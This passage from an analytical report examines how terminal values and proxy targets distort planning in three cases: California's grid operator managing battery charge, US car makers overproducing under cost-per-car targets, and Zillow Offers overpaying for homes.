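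CAISO also blamed its protections against market power. When too few suppliers can serve an area, the software may replace a high bid with a lower default bid. This protects consumers when the supplier is a gas plant, which can still run in the evening, but a battery that discharges at 2 pm because of a lowered bid may have no charge left by then. The committee estimated that lowered bids accounted for only about 10 MW of battery output in an average hour in the summer quarter of 2022. If all of that output had fallen in the afternoons of the ten tightest days, it would have averaged more than 350 MW during those hours, but CAISO had not published the figures needed to check.

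Better bids might not have saved the batteries' energy for the evening peak. The committee could not tell whether other power plants were available to replace the batteries that afternoon. If the only alternatives are other batteries or hydroelectric dams with limited water, changing the bids only changes which of them runs out first.

### Minimum charge levels and manual orders

CAISO can require batteries to hold a minimum charge, much as a chemical plant may have to end its schedule with a minimum stock. On 6 September these limits came too late to help. They affected only one or two batteries until 5 pm, and between 5 and 6 pm they affected about 18 of the 36 to which operators had applied them.

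Operators can also override the software with a manual order, which CAISO calls exceptional dispatch. The orders it reported for 6 September covered only about 350 MW, between 4 and 6 pm, which seems too little to explain why battery output fell from more than 1,500 MW to around zero. Bushnell and colleagues suggest that some batteries may already have been empty. Others may have been charging because they had committed to sell CAISO reserve power and no longer held enough energy to supply it.

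Holding back one battery can also drain another. The software still has to meet demand, so it dispatches the next cheapest source, which may be a battery that has not been ordered to hold its charge. An analysis by CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring suggests that this happened on 6 September, and that operators may have responded by restricting still more batteries. Operators would have had to manage the fleet as a whole to protect the evening supply.

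That has become harder as the fleet has grown. The fleet had 16,531 MW of capacity in June 2026, according to CAISO's *Straw Proposal on Default Energy Bids, Uplift, and State-of-Charge Management Topic Groups* (2026), more than six times the committee's rough figure for 2022. CAISO improved its manual orders in late 2023. Operators can now order a battery to keep a minimum charge instead of holding its output at a fixed level, so they can give the order before the battery runs low. But they cannot give these orders to batteries or dams outside CAISO's own area, even though these trade in the same real-time market.

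### The price spike of 16 August 2023

Restricting too many batteries at once can make electricity scarce even when plenty is stored. On 16 August 2023, five-minute prices in California climbed above $700 per MWh at about 3:45 pm and reached the cap at times before falling at around 4:55. Minimum charge limits prevented about 20 batteries from discharging during the spike. The capacity under these limits rose by a couple of thousand megawatts at around 4 pm.

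A battery with a high bid still discharges if the price rises enough, but one at its minimum charge does not discharge at any price, so the software has to find the power elsewhere or fail to balance supply with demand. Bushnell and colleagues think the limits may have caused the spike by suddenly removing this capacity. The evidence is circumstantial, because CAISO never explained the spike, and prices began to rise shortly before the capacity under the limits jumped. Prices in the 15-minute market mostly stayed below $300, possibly because operators imposed the limits after most of that market's runs had started.

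The restrictions could also be expensive. A battery might sell energy at a low price in the 15-minute market and then, because of its limit, have to buy it back at $1,000 in the five-minute market. CAISO can compensate owners for losses caused by its orders, but an owner who saves energy by bidding high bears any loss from guessing wrong.

About an hour later, operators raised the demand figure in the 15-minute market by more than 4,000 MW. Prices in that market were $2,000 for most of the hour, while five-minute prices were roughly $75 to $125. In effect, CAISO bought power at $2,000 and sold it back at about $125. The committee speculates that the operators may have been trying to preserve battery charge by increasing imports, but it considered the adjustment much too large regardless.

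During a heat wave three weeks earlier, in July 2023, operators had used neither minimum charge limits nor manual orders. Supply fell short of demand at times, apparently in part because batteries were low. CAISO later traced part of the problem to software faults. Operators who rely on the software to see how much charge is left may not know that they need to step in.

### A target for the end of the hour

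Since 2021, owners have been able to set a target charge for their battery at the end of an hour. The target overrides the software's usual search for the cheapest schedule.

Suppose a battery holds 325 MWh at 2 pm and its owner expects to add 50 MWh of cheap solar energy by 3 pm. Under a rule meant to stop batteries from selling too early, the owner sets a 3 pm target of 360 MWh, 15 MWh less than the expected level. Prices then jump, and the battery takes in only 20 MWh, for a total of 345 MWh. The rule forces the owner to buy another 15 MWh before 3 pm, whatever the price. At $1,000 per MWh, that costs $15,000.

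This example comes from Bushnell and colleagues, who say the risk explains why owners rarely use the targets. Few if any owners seem to have used one on 6 September 2022. An owner who sets a target also gives up the right to compensation for losses in that hour and the hour before.

In 2020, before the targets took effect, the Market Surveillance Committee suggested a way around this problem. According to CAISO, the committee recognised that the short real-time horizon caused an end effect, and saw the target as one way to correct it by fixing the amount of energy left at the end of the horizon. It also suggested letting owners put a price on that energy, but CAISO adopted only the target. The price would have been the penalty for missing the target, so a battery could have missed it when buying more energy cost too much.

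Using a price of $300 per MWh instead of a fixed target would limit the cost of keeping energy in the battery. In the example, the software would buy the last 15 MWh only if they cost less than about $300 per MWh. If the market price were $1,000, it would sell energy instead. That is the better choice if evening prices stay below $1,000, but it could leave the battery empty if they go higher. A fixed target would reserve a known amount of energy, but at an unknown cost.

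### Baldick's price on leftover energy

Ross Baldick, an electrical engineer who has since joined the committee, has developed a design that relies on the price alone. In *A state-of-charge based formulation for storage participation in electricity markets* (2026), he argues that hourly bids suit gas plants but not batteries. A gas plant's owner can base a bid on the cost of fuel, but a battery's costs depend on the prices at which it charges and the later prices it gives up by selling now, so its owner has to forecast both. Each owner also has to predict what other battery owners will do, which becomes harder as batteries take a larger share of the market.

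Under Baldick's design, owners no longer bid for each hour. The software calculates the battery's state of charge s from one interval to the next:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \Delta\,(\alpha p_t - \beta g_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the charging power, $g_t$ is the discharging power and Δ is the length of the interval. The ratio α/β is the share of the energy that survives being stored and released. This version leaves out the small amount that leaks away while the battery is idle. The software then chooses the schedule that solves

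$$\min \left\{ C + W - b(s_T - \bar{s}) \right\}$$

where C is the cost of all other supply and W is the wear on the battery. The reference charge $\bar{s}$ is what the battery would hold at the end if it did not trade. The owner supplies b, the value of ending with more energy than that, or the loss from ending with less. This is the general objective from the start of the report, written as a cost, with b as the terminal value. Owners receive payment only for the energy they sell, at the market price. Their valuation b affects the schedule, but nobody pays it to them.

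Baldick tested the design on an invented day divided into six four-hour intervals. The battery starts empty and loses 10% of the energy that goes into it. Fuel-burning plants can supply up to 100 MW at $50 per MWh, while renewable power is free but scarce after 4 pm. The table shows how the evening changes with the battery's size and the owner's value for leftover energy.

| Battery size | Value of leftover energy | Energy left at midnight | Fuel-burning output, 4–8 pm | Fuel-burning output, 8 pm–midnight |
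|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MWh | $40 per MWh | 0 MWh | 75 MW | 0 MW |
| 800 MWh | $55 per MWh | 500 MWh | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1,200 MWh | $40 per MWh | 100 MWh | 0 MW | 0 MW |

When leftover energy is worth $40 per MWh, the software empties the smaller battery, because each MWh it releases replaces fuel-burning generation that costs $50. At $55, running the plants is cheaper than using the battery's energy. The plants produce an extra 500 MWh for $25,000, and the battery keeps 500 MWh that its owner values at $27,500. If that energy turned out to be worth only $30 per MWh the next day, running the plants would have cost $25,000 to save energy worth $15,000.

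The larger battery keeps 100 MWh even at the lower value. It can store enough free power at midday to cover the whole evening, and the last 100 MWh have no better use that day. An owner setting a fixed target would have to predict this amount, but given a price instead, the software calculates it.

Baldick's main argument is that the owner no longer has to forecast prices inside the planning horizon, because the software calculates them. The owner still has to forecast what energy will be worth afterwards, which means the next day's prices for the day-ahead market and prices an hour or so away for the real-time market. Baldick concedes that forecasting the latter remains somewhat problematic. CAISO may be better placed than the owners to make such forecasts, and earlier work he cites used the grid operator's forecasts instead.

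### The example in CAISO's 2026 proposal

CAISO's straw proposal of July 2026 includes a version of this design. It gives the example of a battery that can hold 100 MWh and starts the day with 50. The owner would accept $25 per MWh to end the day with less, and running the battery costs $10 per MWh. The day-ahead software calculates that ending the day with 40 MWh is cheapest.

The software's objective includes a penalty of $25 per MWh for missing energy, or $250 for 10 MWh. If the $10 running cost applies when the battery discharges, and no energy is lost, each MWh has to sell for at least $25 + $10 = $35. At $30, the software would have kept the energy in the battery.

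In real time, the owner makes a new bid for each hour, and the reference becomes the charge planned for that time in the day-ahead schedule. The owner in the example asks $50 per MWh to let the charge fall below that level. Between 1 and 5 pm the software sells earlier than planned, so on the same assumptions prices were at least $60 per MWh.

On 6 September 2022 the batteries also sold early in those hours. In the example, selling early does no harm if evening prices stay near $60. But if prices reach $1,000, the batteries will have sold too early, as they did in 2022, because the owner valued the leftover energy at $50. The new design gives the software a terminal value, but the accuracy of that value depends on the owner's forecast. If owners still had to submit it 75 minutes before the hour, they would be as slow to correct it as they were in 2022.

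The design would fix a narrower fault in the present system by counting the value of leftover energy in every run. Currently, when the real-time software predicts that a battery will become full or empty within its horizon, it relies mainly on the difference between the owner's charging and discharging bids. CAISO notes that this can undo an owner's attempt to save energy by bidding high.

### Objections from owners and the market monitor

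After CAISO first presented the idea in May 2026, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's largest utilities, and the Western Power Trading Forum, a trade group, warned that it could oversimplify how batteries work, ignore limits that apply within the horizon, distort prices and encourage strategic bidding.

CAISO's *Comments on Straw Proposal for Uplift, Default Energy Outage Management* (2026) collects responses to the July version. By August, PG&E had become more positive. It saw merit in the idea and was keen to help develop it, but asked for a separate timetable. The Western Power Trading Forum still saw no need for the idea. NextEra and Vistra, which both own batteries, and the trade group ACP-California opposed taking it further for now.

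Much of the opposition concerned who would control the batteries. Owners now use hourly bids to influence when a battery charges and how often it cycles, which affects how quickly it wears out. NextEra objected that a single value would let CAISO's software make these decisions. It also asked how a battery would sell reserves without hourly energy bids, and how the market would set a price when a battery was the last supplier needed. Southern California Edison and an association of local public power suppliers wanted any new form of bidding to be optional. Edison also worried that owners might inflate the value of leftover energy to withhold supply.

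CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring thought the design could represent batteries better, but disputed how much forecasting it would save battery owners. In real time, owners would still have to forecast prices for the rest of the day to choose a value for each hour, as they already do.

The monitor also objected to using one value for every leftover MWh because, as with the shop's stock, the value of each unit depends on how many are left. Baldick's mathematics already allows the value of each MWh to fall as more energy remains. The monitor asked CAISO to consider letting owners submit different values for different levels of charge.

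The monitor, however, wanted CAISO to fix its compensation payments first. An owner who sells energy in the day-ahead market and cannot deliver it has to buy it back at the real-time price. This should discourage owners from letting a battery run down early, but the payments can shield them from the cost. The monitor argued that the new bids would not change this incentive.

### Default bids that rise before the peak

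The most nearly finished part of the July proposal covers the default bids that CAISO substitutes for owners' bids when it suspects market power. A formula sets the minimum price for stored energy in these bids. For a four-hour battery, it normally starts from the fourth-highest hourly price of the day. The battery can sell at full power for only four hours, so if it uses energy early, it loses a sale in the hour with that price.

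The current formula sets the default bid at the fourth-highest price plus 10%. To stop the software from using batteries before the evening, CAISO proposed multiplying that price by 1.4 instead and, in real time, by 1.4 again in the hours before it occurs. If the fourth-highest price is $100, the default bid would rise from $110 to $196 before that hour and to $140 afterwards, leaving aside other adjustments.

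Several battery owners supported the higher bids. The market monitor argued that these bids would overstate the value of stored energy in nearly all cases, especially during the peak, when its opportunity cost is falling because few high-priced hours remain. In 2024 and 2025, the day's fourth-highest price came most often between 9 and 10 pm, and on those days the higher multiplier would apply through most of the evening peak. California's advocate for utility customers warned that the software might then run gas plants while batteries held energy that the grid needed. The monitor had also found little evidence that low default bids were causing early discharge.

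Comments on the July proposal closed on 5 August 2026. Most respondents supported some form of new default bid. The new form of bidding was still a concept for discussion, and several respondents wanted CAISO to defer it or move it to a separate process. CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (2026), a presentation from the July meeting, scheduled a revised proposal for 2 September and a draft final proposal for 28 October.

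## Car makers: producing more to lower the cost per car

At the end of each year, a car maker must value the cars it has built but not sold, much as a battery owner must value leftover energy. The usual method is absorption costing, which spreads a factory's fixed costs, such as machinery and managers' salaries, over all the cars it built that year. The company records a car's share of these costs as an expense only when it sells the car. Until then, the share counts as part of the value of the company's stock.

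*Is It Time to "Retire" Full Costing?* traces the US requirement to use this method in published accounts to 1947, when fixed overheads were a fairly small part of a product's cost. By 2006, fixed costs were about half of all manufacturing costs at one large US car maker.

### How unsold cars raise profit

Suppose a factory can build 100,000 cars a year and has fixed costs of $600 million. Each car also needs $10,000 of parts and labour. Customers will buy 60,000 cars a year at $22,000 each.

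| | Build 60,000 | Build 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per car | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Full cost per car | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Reported profit | $120 million | $360 million |
| Cash received less cash spent | $120 million | −$280 million |
| Value of unsold cars in the accounts | $0 | $640 million |

Sales are the same in both columns. Building 40,000 more cars triples the reported profit because $240 million of fixed costs is assigned to unsold cars, but the company also spends another $400 million on parts and labour.

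The following year, customers again want 60,000 cars, and the company has to discount the 40,000 left over from last year by $3,000 each. If it sells those and builds only 20,000 new ones, it loses $240 million. Its profit over the two years is then $120 million, half of what it would have earned by building 60,000 each year. Managers can postpone the loss by building another 100,000 cars. The company then reports a profit of $240 million for the second year, although it has spent $400 million more than it took in and has 80,000 unsold cars.

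In each column of the table, reported profit equals cash flow plus the value of the unsold cars. That value acts as a terminal value, and $16,000 per car is much too high. Next year, an unsold car saves the company $10,000 by taking the place of a new one, but it sells for $3,000 less, so it is worth $7,000. The extra 40,000 cars cost $400 million to build and are worth $280 million, so a planner using the $7,000 value would build only 60,000 cars.

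Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories*, the main international rule on valuing stock, a company must reduce the recorded value of goods that it expects to sell for less than they cost. The rule would not require a reduction here, because last year's cars still sell for $19,000, which is more than they cost.

### Overproduction at a US car maker

Brüggen, Krishnan and Sedatole (2011), in *Drivers and Consequences of Short-Term Production Decisions*, investigated why US car makers built more cars than customers wanted. In late 2006 they interviewed ten managers at an unnamed Big Three car maker (GM, Ford or Chrysler). The company's factories were running at 56% of capacity. Managers at various levels, including production planners, had cost-per-vehicle targets that affected their rewards.

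Managers, not software, made the production decisions. The strategy manager described the process as "basically we talk ourselves into overproduction". Planners started from the economics department's estimate of how many cars customers would buy without rebates or other incentives. If building that many would leave the unit cost above target, they considered extra features or a different price, and raised the estimate. The company then decided to build a little more to fill capacity. When marketing staff objected that they could not sell so many, senior managers told them that the profit target required it.

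The managers knew this was expensive. The company spent $343 million on storage in 2006, and an internal study found that a vehicle stored for 360 days cost $50 more in warranty repairs than one sold within 60 days. That year, a team of production managers and suppliers told the executive committee that the practice contradicted the company's strategy. But the strategy manager pointed out that someone who gave up profit now might not still be in the job when the benefits arrived.

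The timing also suggests that the targets mattered. The company put less emphasis on cost until 2003. In 2004, when it switched to a cost-cutting strategy, the cost of holding stock rose tenfold, according to one manager.

Brüggen and colleagues then analysed monthly data on 132 car models for 2005 and 2006, including 103 from the Big Three. They defined excess production as output above an outside firm's forecast from a year earlier. Median output was 10% below the forecast, so most models were not overproduced by this measure. Excess production was 0.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of spare capacity, which they calculated as capacity minus the same forecast. Part of this link may be an artefact, because a forecast that was too low would raise both figures. When the researchers calculated spare capacity using the previous year's output instead of the forecast, the estimate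 fell to 0.11 points.

The measured side effects were statistically significant but small. When excess production was ten percentage points higher, car makers spent about $66,000 more on advertising per model per month, compared with an average of $3.4 million. Stock was higher by about a third of a day's sales, compared with an average of 32 days. Rebates were higher by 0.03% of the selling price, compared with an average of about 10%.

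Rebates were more strongly linked to brand image, which the researchers measured with an annual J.D. Power survey of new owners. Each extra percentage point of rebate was associated with a score about 2 points lower, on an index that averaged 853. This may be partly because unappealing cars need larger rebates, but the result was similar when the researchers controlled for the previous year's score. More advertising was associated with a slightly better score.

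Firms in other industries face the same temptation. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence that firms overproduce to avoid reporting a loss. According to *The Implications of Absorption Cost Accounting and Production Decisions*, overproduction raised the current year's return on assets at firms with high fixed costs, but their later results worsened only if they also had rising inventories and falling sales, and issued new shares.

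### What a planner would do with the same target

Suppose the company in the example gave the decision to a planner and told it to keep the full cost per car at or below $17,000. With q cars built, the condition is

$$10{,}000 + \frac{600{,}000{,}000}{q} \le 17{,}000$$

The planner would have to build at least 85,715 cars even if customers wanted only 30,000, because the condition does not include demand. If the company told it to minimise the cost per car, it would build 100,000. It would not need a forecast to choose a higher volume, whereas the managers needed several rounds of optimistic forecasting to justify one.

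A longer horizon would not help, because running the factory at full capacity gives the lowest unit cost every year. Maximising reported profit over two years would not help either. Running at full capacity in both years gives a total reported profit of $600 million, compared with $240 million for building to demand, because the accounts still overvalue the 80,000 cars left at the end.

### When a full factory makes sense

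Car makers also had a reasonable argument for high output. Their contracts protected many workers from layoffs, so they had to pay those workers even when demand was low. In an interview with the magazine CFO, Sedatole described the economist's version of this argument, that a company gains from any car it can sell for more than its variable cost. She called this very short-term thinking because it leaves out the cost of holding so much stock.

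The argument depends on who buys the extra cars. If 40,000 additional customers would pay $13,000 each, the company in the example earns $3,000 per car, a total of $120 million. It loses that gain if the low price forces it to cut the price of the other 60,000 cars by $2,000 each. If $2,000 of the $10,000 spent on each car is wages the company must pay anyway, it gains from any additional sale above $8,000. But idle labour does not justify the extra cars in the original example, because they only replaced cars that the same workers could have built a year later.

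Brüggen and colleagues had no data on the profit from extra sales, so they could not tell whether overproduction cost the industry money overall. They also accept that overproducing to avoid layoffs may sometimes be worthwhile.

High output may also serve local officials who want jobs, even when car makers' profits are low. Reuters' *China is sending its world-beating auto industry into a tailspin* describes local governments that give car makers cheap land and subsidies in return for commitments on production and tax revenue. By 2026, China had factories for about 63 million vehicles a year, more than three times expected domestic sales, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Car Industry Is Wowing the World—but Crashing at Home*. Exports absorb some of the difference, but the industry's profit margin in the first eight months of the year was only 3.6%.

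### Why strong incentives can backfire

Car makers could easily measure the cost per car, but not the damage to their brand. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a mathematical model to show why an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks may want to offer a smaller bonus for those tasks. The bonus makes the worker put more effort into the measured tasks, which leaves less for the others if the tasks compete for the worker's time.

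For one measured and one unmeasured task, and a worker who does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus can be written as

$$\alpha = B_1 - \kappa B_2$$

Here $B_1$ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, $B_2$ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and κ is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If $B_1$ is 10, $B_2$ is 12 and κ is 0.5, the best bonus is 4 per unit, below the 10 that the measured work is worth. If κ is 1, no positive bonus is worthwhile. If κ is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be higher than 10.

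Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move effort freely between it and the measured task. The result depends on people doing some work without a bonus and dividing it as the employer asks.

Software has no such willingness to work. Halving every number in a planner's objective leaves its plan unchanged, and setting them all to zero makes every plan score the same. Reducing the weight on unit cost therefore helps only if the objective includes something else for the planner to trade off against it.

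Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that when performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict what the worker may do instead of paying for results. This applies more directly to software. If the company in the example allowed no more than 5,000 unsold cars, a planner minimising unit cost would build 65,000. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, but that would be difficult here because the production volume affects both the unit cost and the number of unsold cars.

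### Changing what counts as profit

The company could instead count all its fixed costs as an expense in the year it pays them. In the example, reported profit would then be $120 million whether the company built 60,000 cars or 100,000, because only sales would affect profit. Published accounts must follow the official rules, but Krishnan told CFO that companies should not use those rules for internal decisions. She suggested recording the cost of excess capacity as an expense in the internal accounts.

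This works only if a sale means a sale to a driver. US car makers recorded revenue when they shipped a car to a dealer. Világgazdaság's *Kínai autópiac* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes complaints by Chinese dealers that manufacturers push cars onto them at the end of the year to meet annual targets. The dealers had about 3 million unsold cars at the end of 2025. Counting retail sales does not entirely solve the problem, since some dealers sell unused cars into the second-hand market. According to Fortune (2025), many people see this as a way for car makers to inflate their sales.

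US accounting rules have included a weaker correction since 2005. They require companies to spread fixed costs over normal production and to treat the cost of abnormal idle capacity as an immediate expense (FASB, 2004). If normal production in the example is 100,000 cars, each car's full cost is $16,000 however many the factory builds, so a unit-cost target no longer rewards volume. A profit target still does, because building 60,000 cars leaves a $240 million charge for idle capacity and building 100,000 removes it.

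*Does SFAS No. 151 Trigger More Overproduction?* (2014) found that abnormal production costs at US manufacturers rose after the rule took effect, and suggested that the visible charge gave managers another reason to overproduce. The study compared the years before and after the change, so the rise may have other causes. Outsiders can rarely check how companies apply the rule. Of the 1,256 manufacturers examined in *Manufacturer's Reporting of Abnormal Excess Capacity Costs* (2022), only eight disclosed the amount of their adjustment for 2020, when the pandemic disrupted production.

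A charge for unsold stock can also work if it is large enough. At $6,000 per unsold car, the charge cancels the $240 million gain from building 100,000 cars. A planner maximising reported profit would still build about 77,500, because the first extra cars each move more fixed cost into stock than later ones. The planner would build only 60,000 if the charge were at least $10,000 per car. The US car maker paid for storage and rebates, but these costs appeared elsewhere in its accounts, so the managers setting production volumes had little reason to consider them.

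### Weighting several measures

The same company already used a scorecard with several measures, but many, such as cost and labour hours per vehicle, improved when it built more cars. In a Ford filing quoted by Brüggen and colleagues, pre-tax profit had 75% of the weight, and cost, market share and quality shared the other 25%. Overproduction can improve profit and cost in the short run, and market share too if rebates bring in more buyers. Adding measures helps only if at least one of them gets worse when the company overproduces, and if that measure has enough weight to change the decision.

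Brüggen and colleagues propose basing managers' rewards partly on brand image. Suppose a planner must choose between the two plans in the table, and the company expects building 100,000 cars to lower its brand score by 20 points. If the planner's objective subtracts $10 million from reported profit for each point lost, the penalty is $200 million and the planner still builds 100,000 cars. At $15 million a point, the penalty is $300 million and it builds 60,000.

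The 20 points are invented, and the study's estimates imply that the extra rebates and stock would lower the score by only about one point. With so small a loss, the weight would have to be more than $200 million a point to stop the overproduction, so correcting the value of unsold cars would be more practical. The planner would also need a forecast of the brand score, because J.D. Power surveys owners two to six months after they buy their cars.

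## Zillow Offers: buying more homes than it could sell at a profit

Zillow runs a US property website and publishes the Zestimate, a software estimate of a home's value. In April 2018 it also began buying homes through a business called Zillow Offers, which aimed to renovate and resell each one within a few months. Zillow had to estimate each home's resale value before making an offer. It closed the business in November 2021 after paying too much for thousands of homes.

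### How Zillow set its offers

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder suit, summarizes the shareholders' account of how Zillow made offers. An owner who liked the Zestimate for their home could ask for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and then computer models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow based its cash offer on the result. In February 2021 it began making initial offers in some areas without a pricing expert.

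The predicted resale price served as the home's terminal value. If the prediction was too high, Zillow overpaid, and if it was too low, the owner sold to someone else.

Zillow's chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told investors in September 2021 that the return per home should stay within two percentage points of breakeven. Zillow Group (2026) said in a petition to the Supreme Court that it put growth ahead of profit per home because sellers would go elsewhere if it took too much profit.

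After returning as chief executive in 2019, Rich Barton set a target of 5,000 homes a month. In *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*, Wacksman defended the emphasis on volume to Lambert (2022), saying that the technology had a high fixed cost that only a very large number of sales could cover. Car makers had the same reason to fill their factories, which also had high fixed costs.

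### The losses of 2021

Zillow made a record profit in the first quarter of 2021 and sped up its buying. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Some of that gap is normal for a growing business, because a home bought in September may not sell until winter. The prices Zillow paid were a bigger problem than the number of unsold homes.

On 2 November 2021, Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy (Zillow Group, 2021). *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the company owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy another 8,200. Across all 18,000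 homes, the two losses average roughly $30,000 per home.

Lambert traced one of Zillow's purchases, a house near Cincinnati. The owners had listed it for $338,500, and Zillow paid $350,000. Zillow asked $366,000, found no buyer at that price, and sold the house three months later for $329,000. It lost $21,000, not counting closing and holding costs.

Zillow stopped making new offers in mid-October. About two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc reported that two-thirds of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

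### Zillow's explanation: forecasts and capital

Barton said Zillow had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and could not do it accurately enough. According to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021), he called the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible".

The returns fit this explanation. In the second quarter, Zillow earned 5.76% per home, well above its target range, but by November, Zillow Group (2021) expected to lose 5% to 7%. A company might miss its range this widely in both directions if prices were hard to predict. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, gave a similar explanation, telling Builder (2021) that the pandemic had broken economists' models.

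But the return on a home depends on what Zillow paid as well as on its forecast. If managers raised the offer above the price the software suggested, the loss would be larger even if the forecast was perfect.

Barton's other reason was that the business could be profitable only at a large scale, which would require too much of the company's own money (Fortune, 2021). If Zillow had bought 5,000 homes a month and held each for five months, it would have owned $9.7 billion of homes at its average third-quarter sale price of about $387,000. A 6% loss on those homes would have been $580 million. The whole company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments.

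That is a good reason not to expand, but it doesn't explain why Zillow overpaid for homes in the summer of 2021. The company had enough money to buy them, and would presumably have bought fewer if it had had less money.

### Limits on renovation and resale

When Zillow stopped making offers in October, it instead blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers and supplies.

The backlog had a fairly small effect on sales. Zillow's home-selling division took in $1.19 billion in the third quarter, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, and the company attributed the shortfall mainly to limits on renovation and resale. At the average sale price, the shortfall was about 680 homes. Zillow bought 6,648 more homes than it sold that quarter, so meeting the sales forecast would have reduced the surplus by only about a tenth.

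A renovation delay adds interest and upkeep, and the original price forecast has to hold for longer. If Zillow forecasts a sale in four months and the renovation takes three months longer than planned, the home sells at the market price seven months after the forecast. The delay doesn't by itself make the home worth less than it cost. In a rising market it could have helped, but in 2021 price growth was slowing.

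The shareholders blame Zillow for the backlog. They allege that it ordered fewer repairs and paid contractors less to recover some of the money it had overpaid for homes, and that contractors then refused its jobs. If so, the high offers partly caused the shortage of capacity. Zillow blamed the wider economy, and no court has decided between these accounts.

### Project Ketchup

In the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, Parker and Putzier (2021) traced the trouble to the spring, when Zillow was making more money than expected but was behind its rival Opendoor and on course to miss its annual target for home purchases. According to someone who attended a meeting of executives and managers, the head of Zillow Offers called the situation "code red". The company then started a plan to buy more homes faster, which it called Project Ketchup because it had to catch up.

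The shareholders say managers carried out this plan by adding "overlays", percentage increases on the price that the software and pricing analysts had recommended. Their complaint puts the average increase at 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021. Their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) gives a maximum of 7%. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after they began. In August it told investors that better pricing models and strong demand from sellers had produced the increase in purchases.

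Zillow accepts that people changed the offers and that it didn't rely on algorithms alone, but it disputes the other side's account of why. It argues that adjusting an offer is no different from adjusting the pricing model, and says it made the changes to avoid offering too little while home prices were rising fast. When price growth slowed in the summer, the adjustments turned out to be too large.

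Zillow's account is numerically plausible. Increases of 4% to 7% would have lowered a 5.76% return to between about 1.8% and −1.2%, which is within the target range. But they would also have helped Zillow reach its purchase target, so their size doesn't show why Zillow made them.

The overlays also seem too small to explain the whole loss. The return per home fell by about 11 to 13 percentage points between the second quarter and the November estimate. Overlays of 4% to 7% would account for 4 to 7 of those points, leaving roughly 4 to 9 for slower price growth, forecast errors and other costs. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover homes that Zillow bought at different times.

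Kahn described a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow was asking 7% less than it had paid, but the expected loss across the whole sample was 2%. Such differences could come from poor local forecasts or from larger overlays in some cities.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Even a forecast that is right on average can lead a buyer to overpay, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose two homes will each resell for $400,000. The software predicts $380,000 for one and $420,000 for the other, and Zillow offers those amounts. A rival offers $390,000 for each. Ignoring fees and other costs, this is what happens if managers raise or lower both offers by 5%:

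| Change to both offers | Zillow's offers | Homes bought | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $380,000 and $420,000 | 1 | −$20,000 |
| Up 5% | $399,000 and $441,000 | 2 | −$40,000 |
| Down 5% | $361,000 and $399,000 | 1 | $1,000 |

Raising the offers doubles both the number of purchases and the total loss. The average loss is $20,000 per home with or without the increase, so no one could tell from it whether the forecast or the managers were to blame. A poor proxy metric and a poor forecast are two of the five causes that can look alike from outside, and here they produce the same average loss.

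Zillow could increase its home purchases within weeks by offering more, but it learned the return on those homes only after they sold. The high returns that managers saw in the spring came from offers made months earlier. Like the car makers' targets, the purchase target rewarded a result that managers could measure immediately and left out a cost that appeared later.

### Which decisions people made

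The complaint and Zillow's own statements suggest the following division of work.

| Decision | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Current value of a home | Calculated the Zestimate | Pricing experts adjusted it, except for some initial offers from February 2021 |
| Resale date and price | Predicted both | |
| Amount of the offer | Supplied the starting price | Managers added overlays |
| Number of homes to buy | | Barton set the target |
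| Repairs and contractors' pay | | Managers set the scope and rates |
| Stopping purchases and closing the business | | Executives decided |

The overlays were overrides, meaning changes people made to the software's proposed decisions. An override can correct a forecast known to be too low, but Zillow's managers also had a purchase target to meet. Recording the reason for each increase would have helped to distinguish forecast corrections from increases made to meet the target.

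Wacksman called the two-point range around breakeven a guardrail, which usually means a fixed limit on what a planner may do. But the range applied to the return after a sale, when it was too late to change the offer. A limit on the overlay itself would have applied at the time of purchase. Zillow could also have limited new purchases to the number of homes its contractors could renovate, or counted a home towards the target only if it was expected to break even despite a forecast error of several per cent. Each of these rules would have reduced purchases and made the target harder to reach.

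### The shareholder suit

Shareholders sued in November 2021, in a case first called Barua v. Zillow and now Jaeger v. Zillow. They claim that Zillow misled investors about its pricing models, its renovation savings and the reasons for its rapid growth.

In December 2022 the court allowed most of the suit to continue. At that stage a judge must treat the complaint's factual claims as true, so the ruling did not establish that Project Ketchup worked as the shareholders describe. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) let investors who bought Zillow stock between 5 August and 2 November 2021 sue as a group. It repeats the complaint's claims about overlays without deciding whether they are true.

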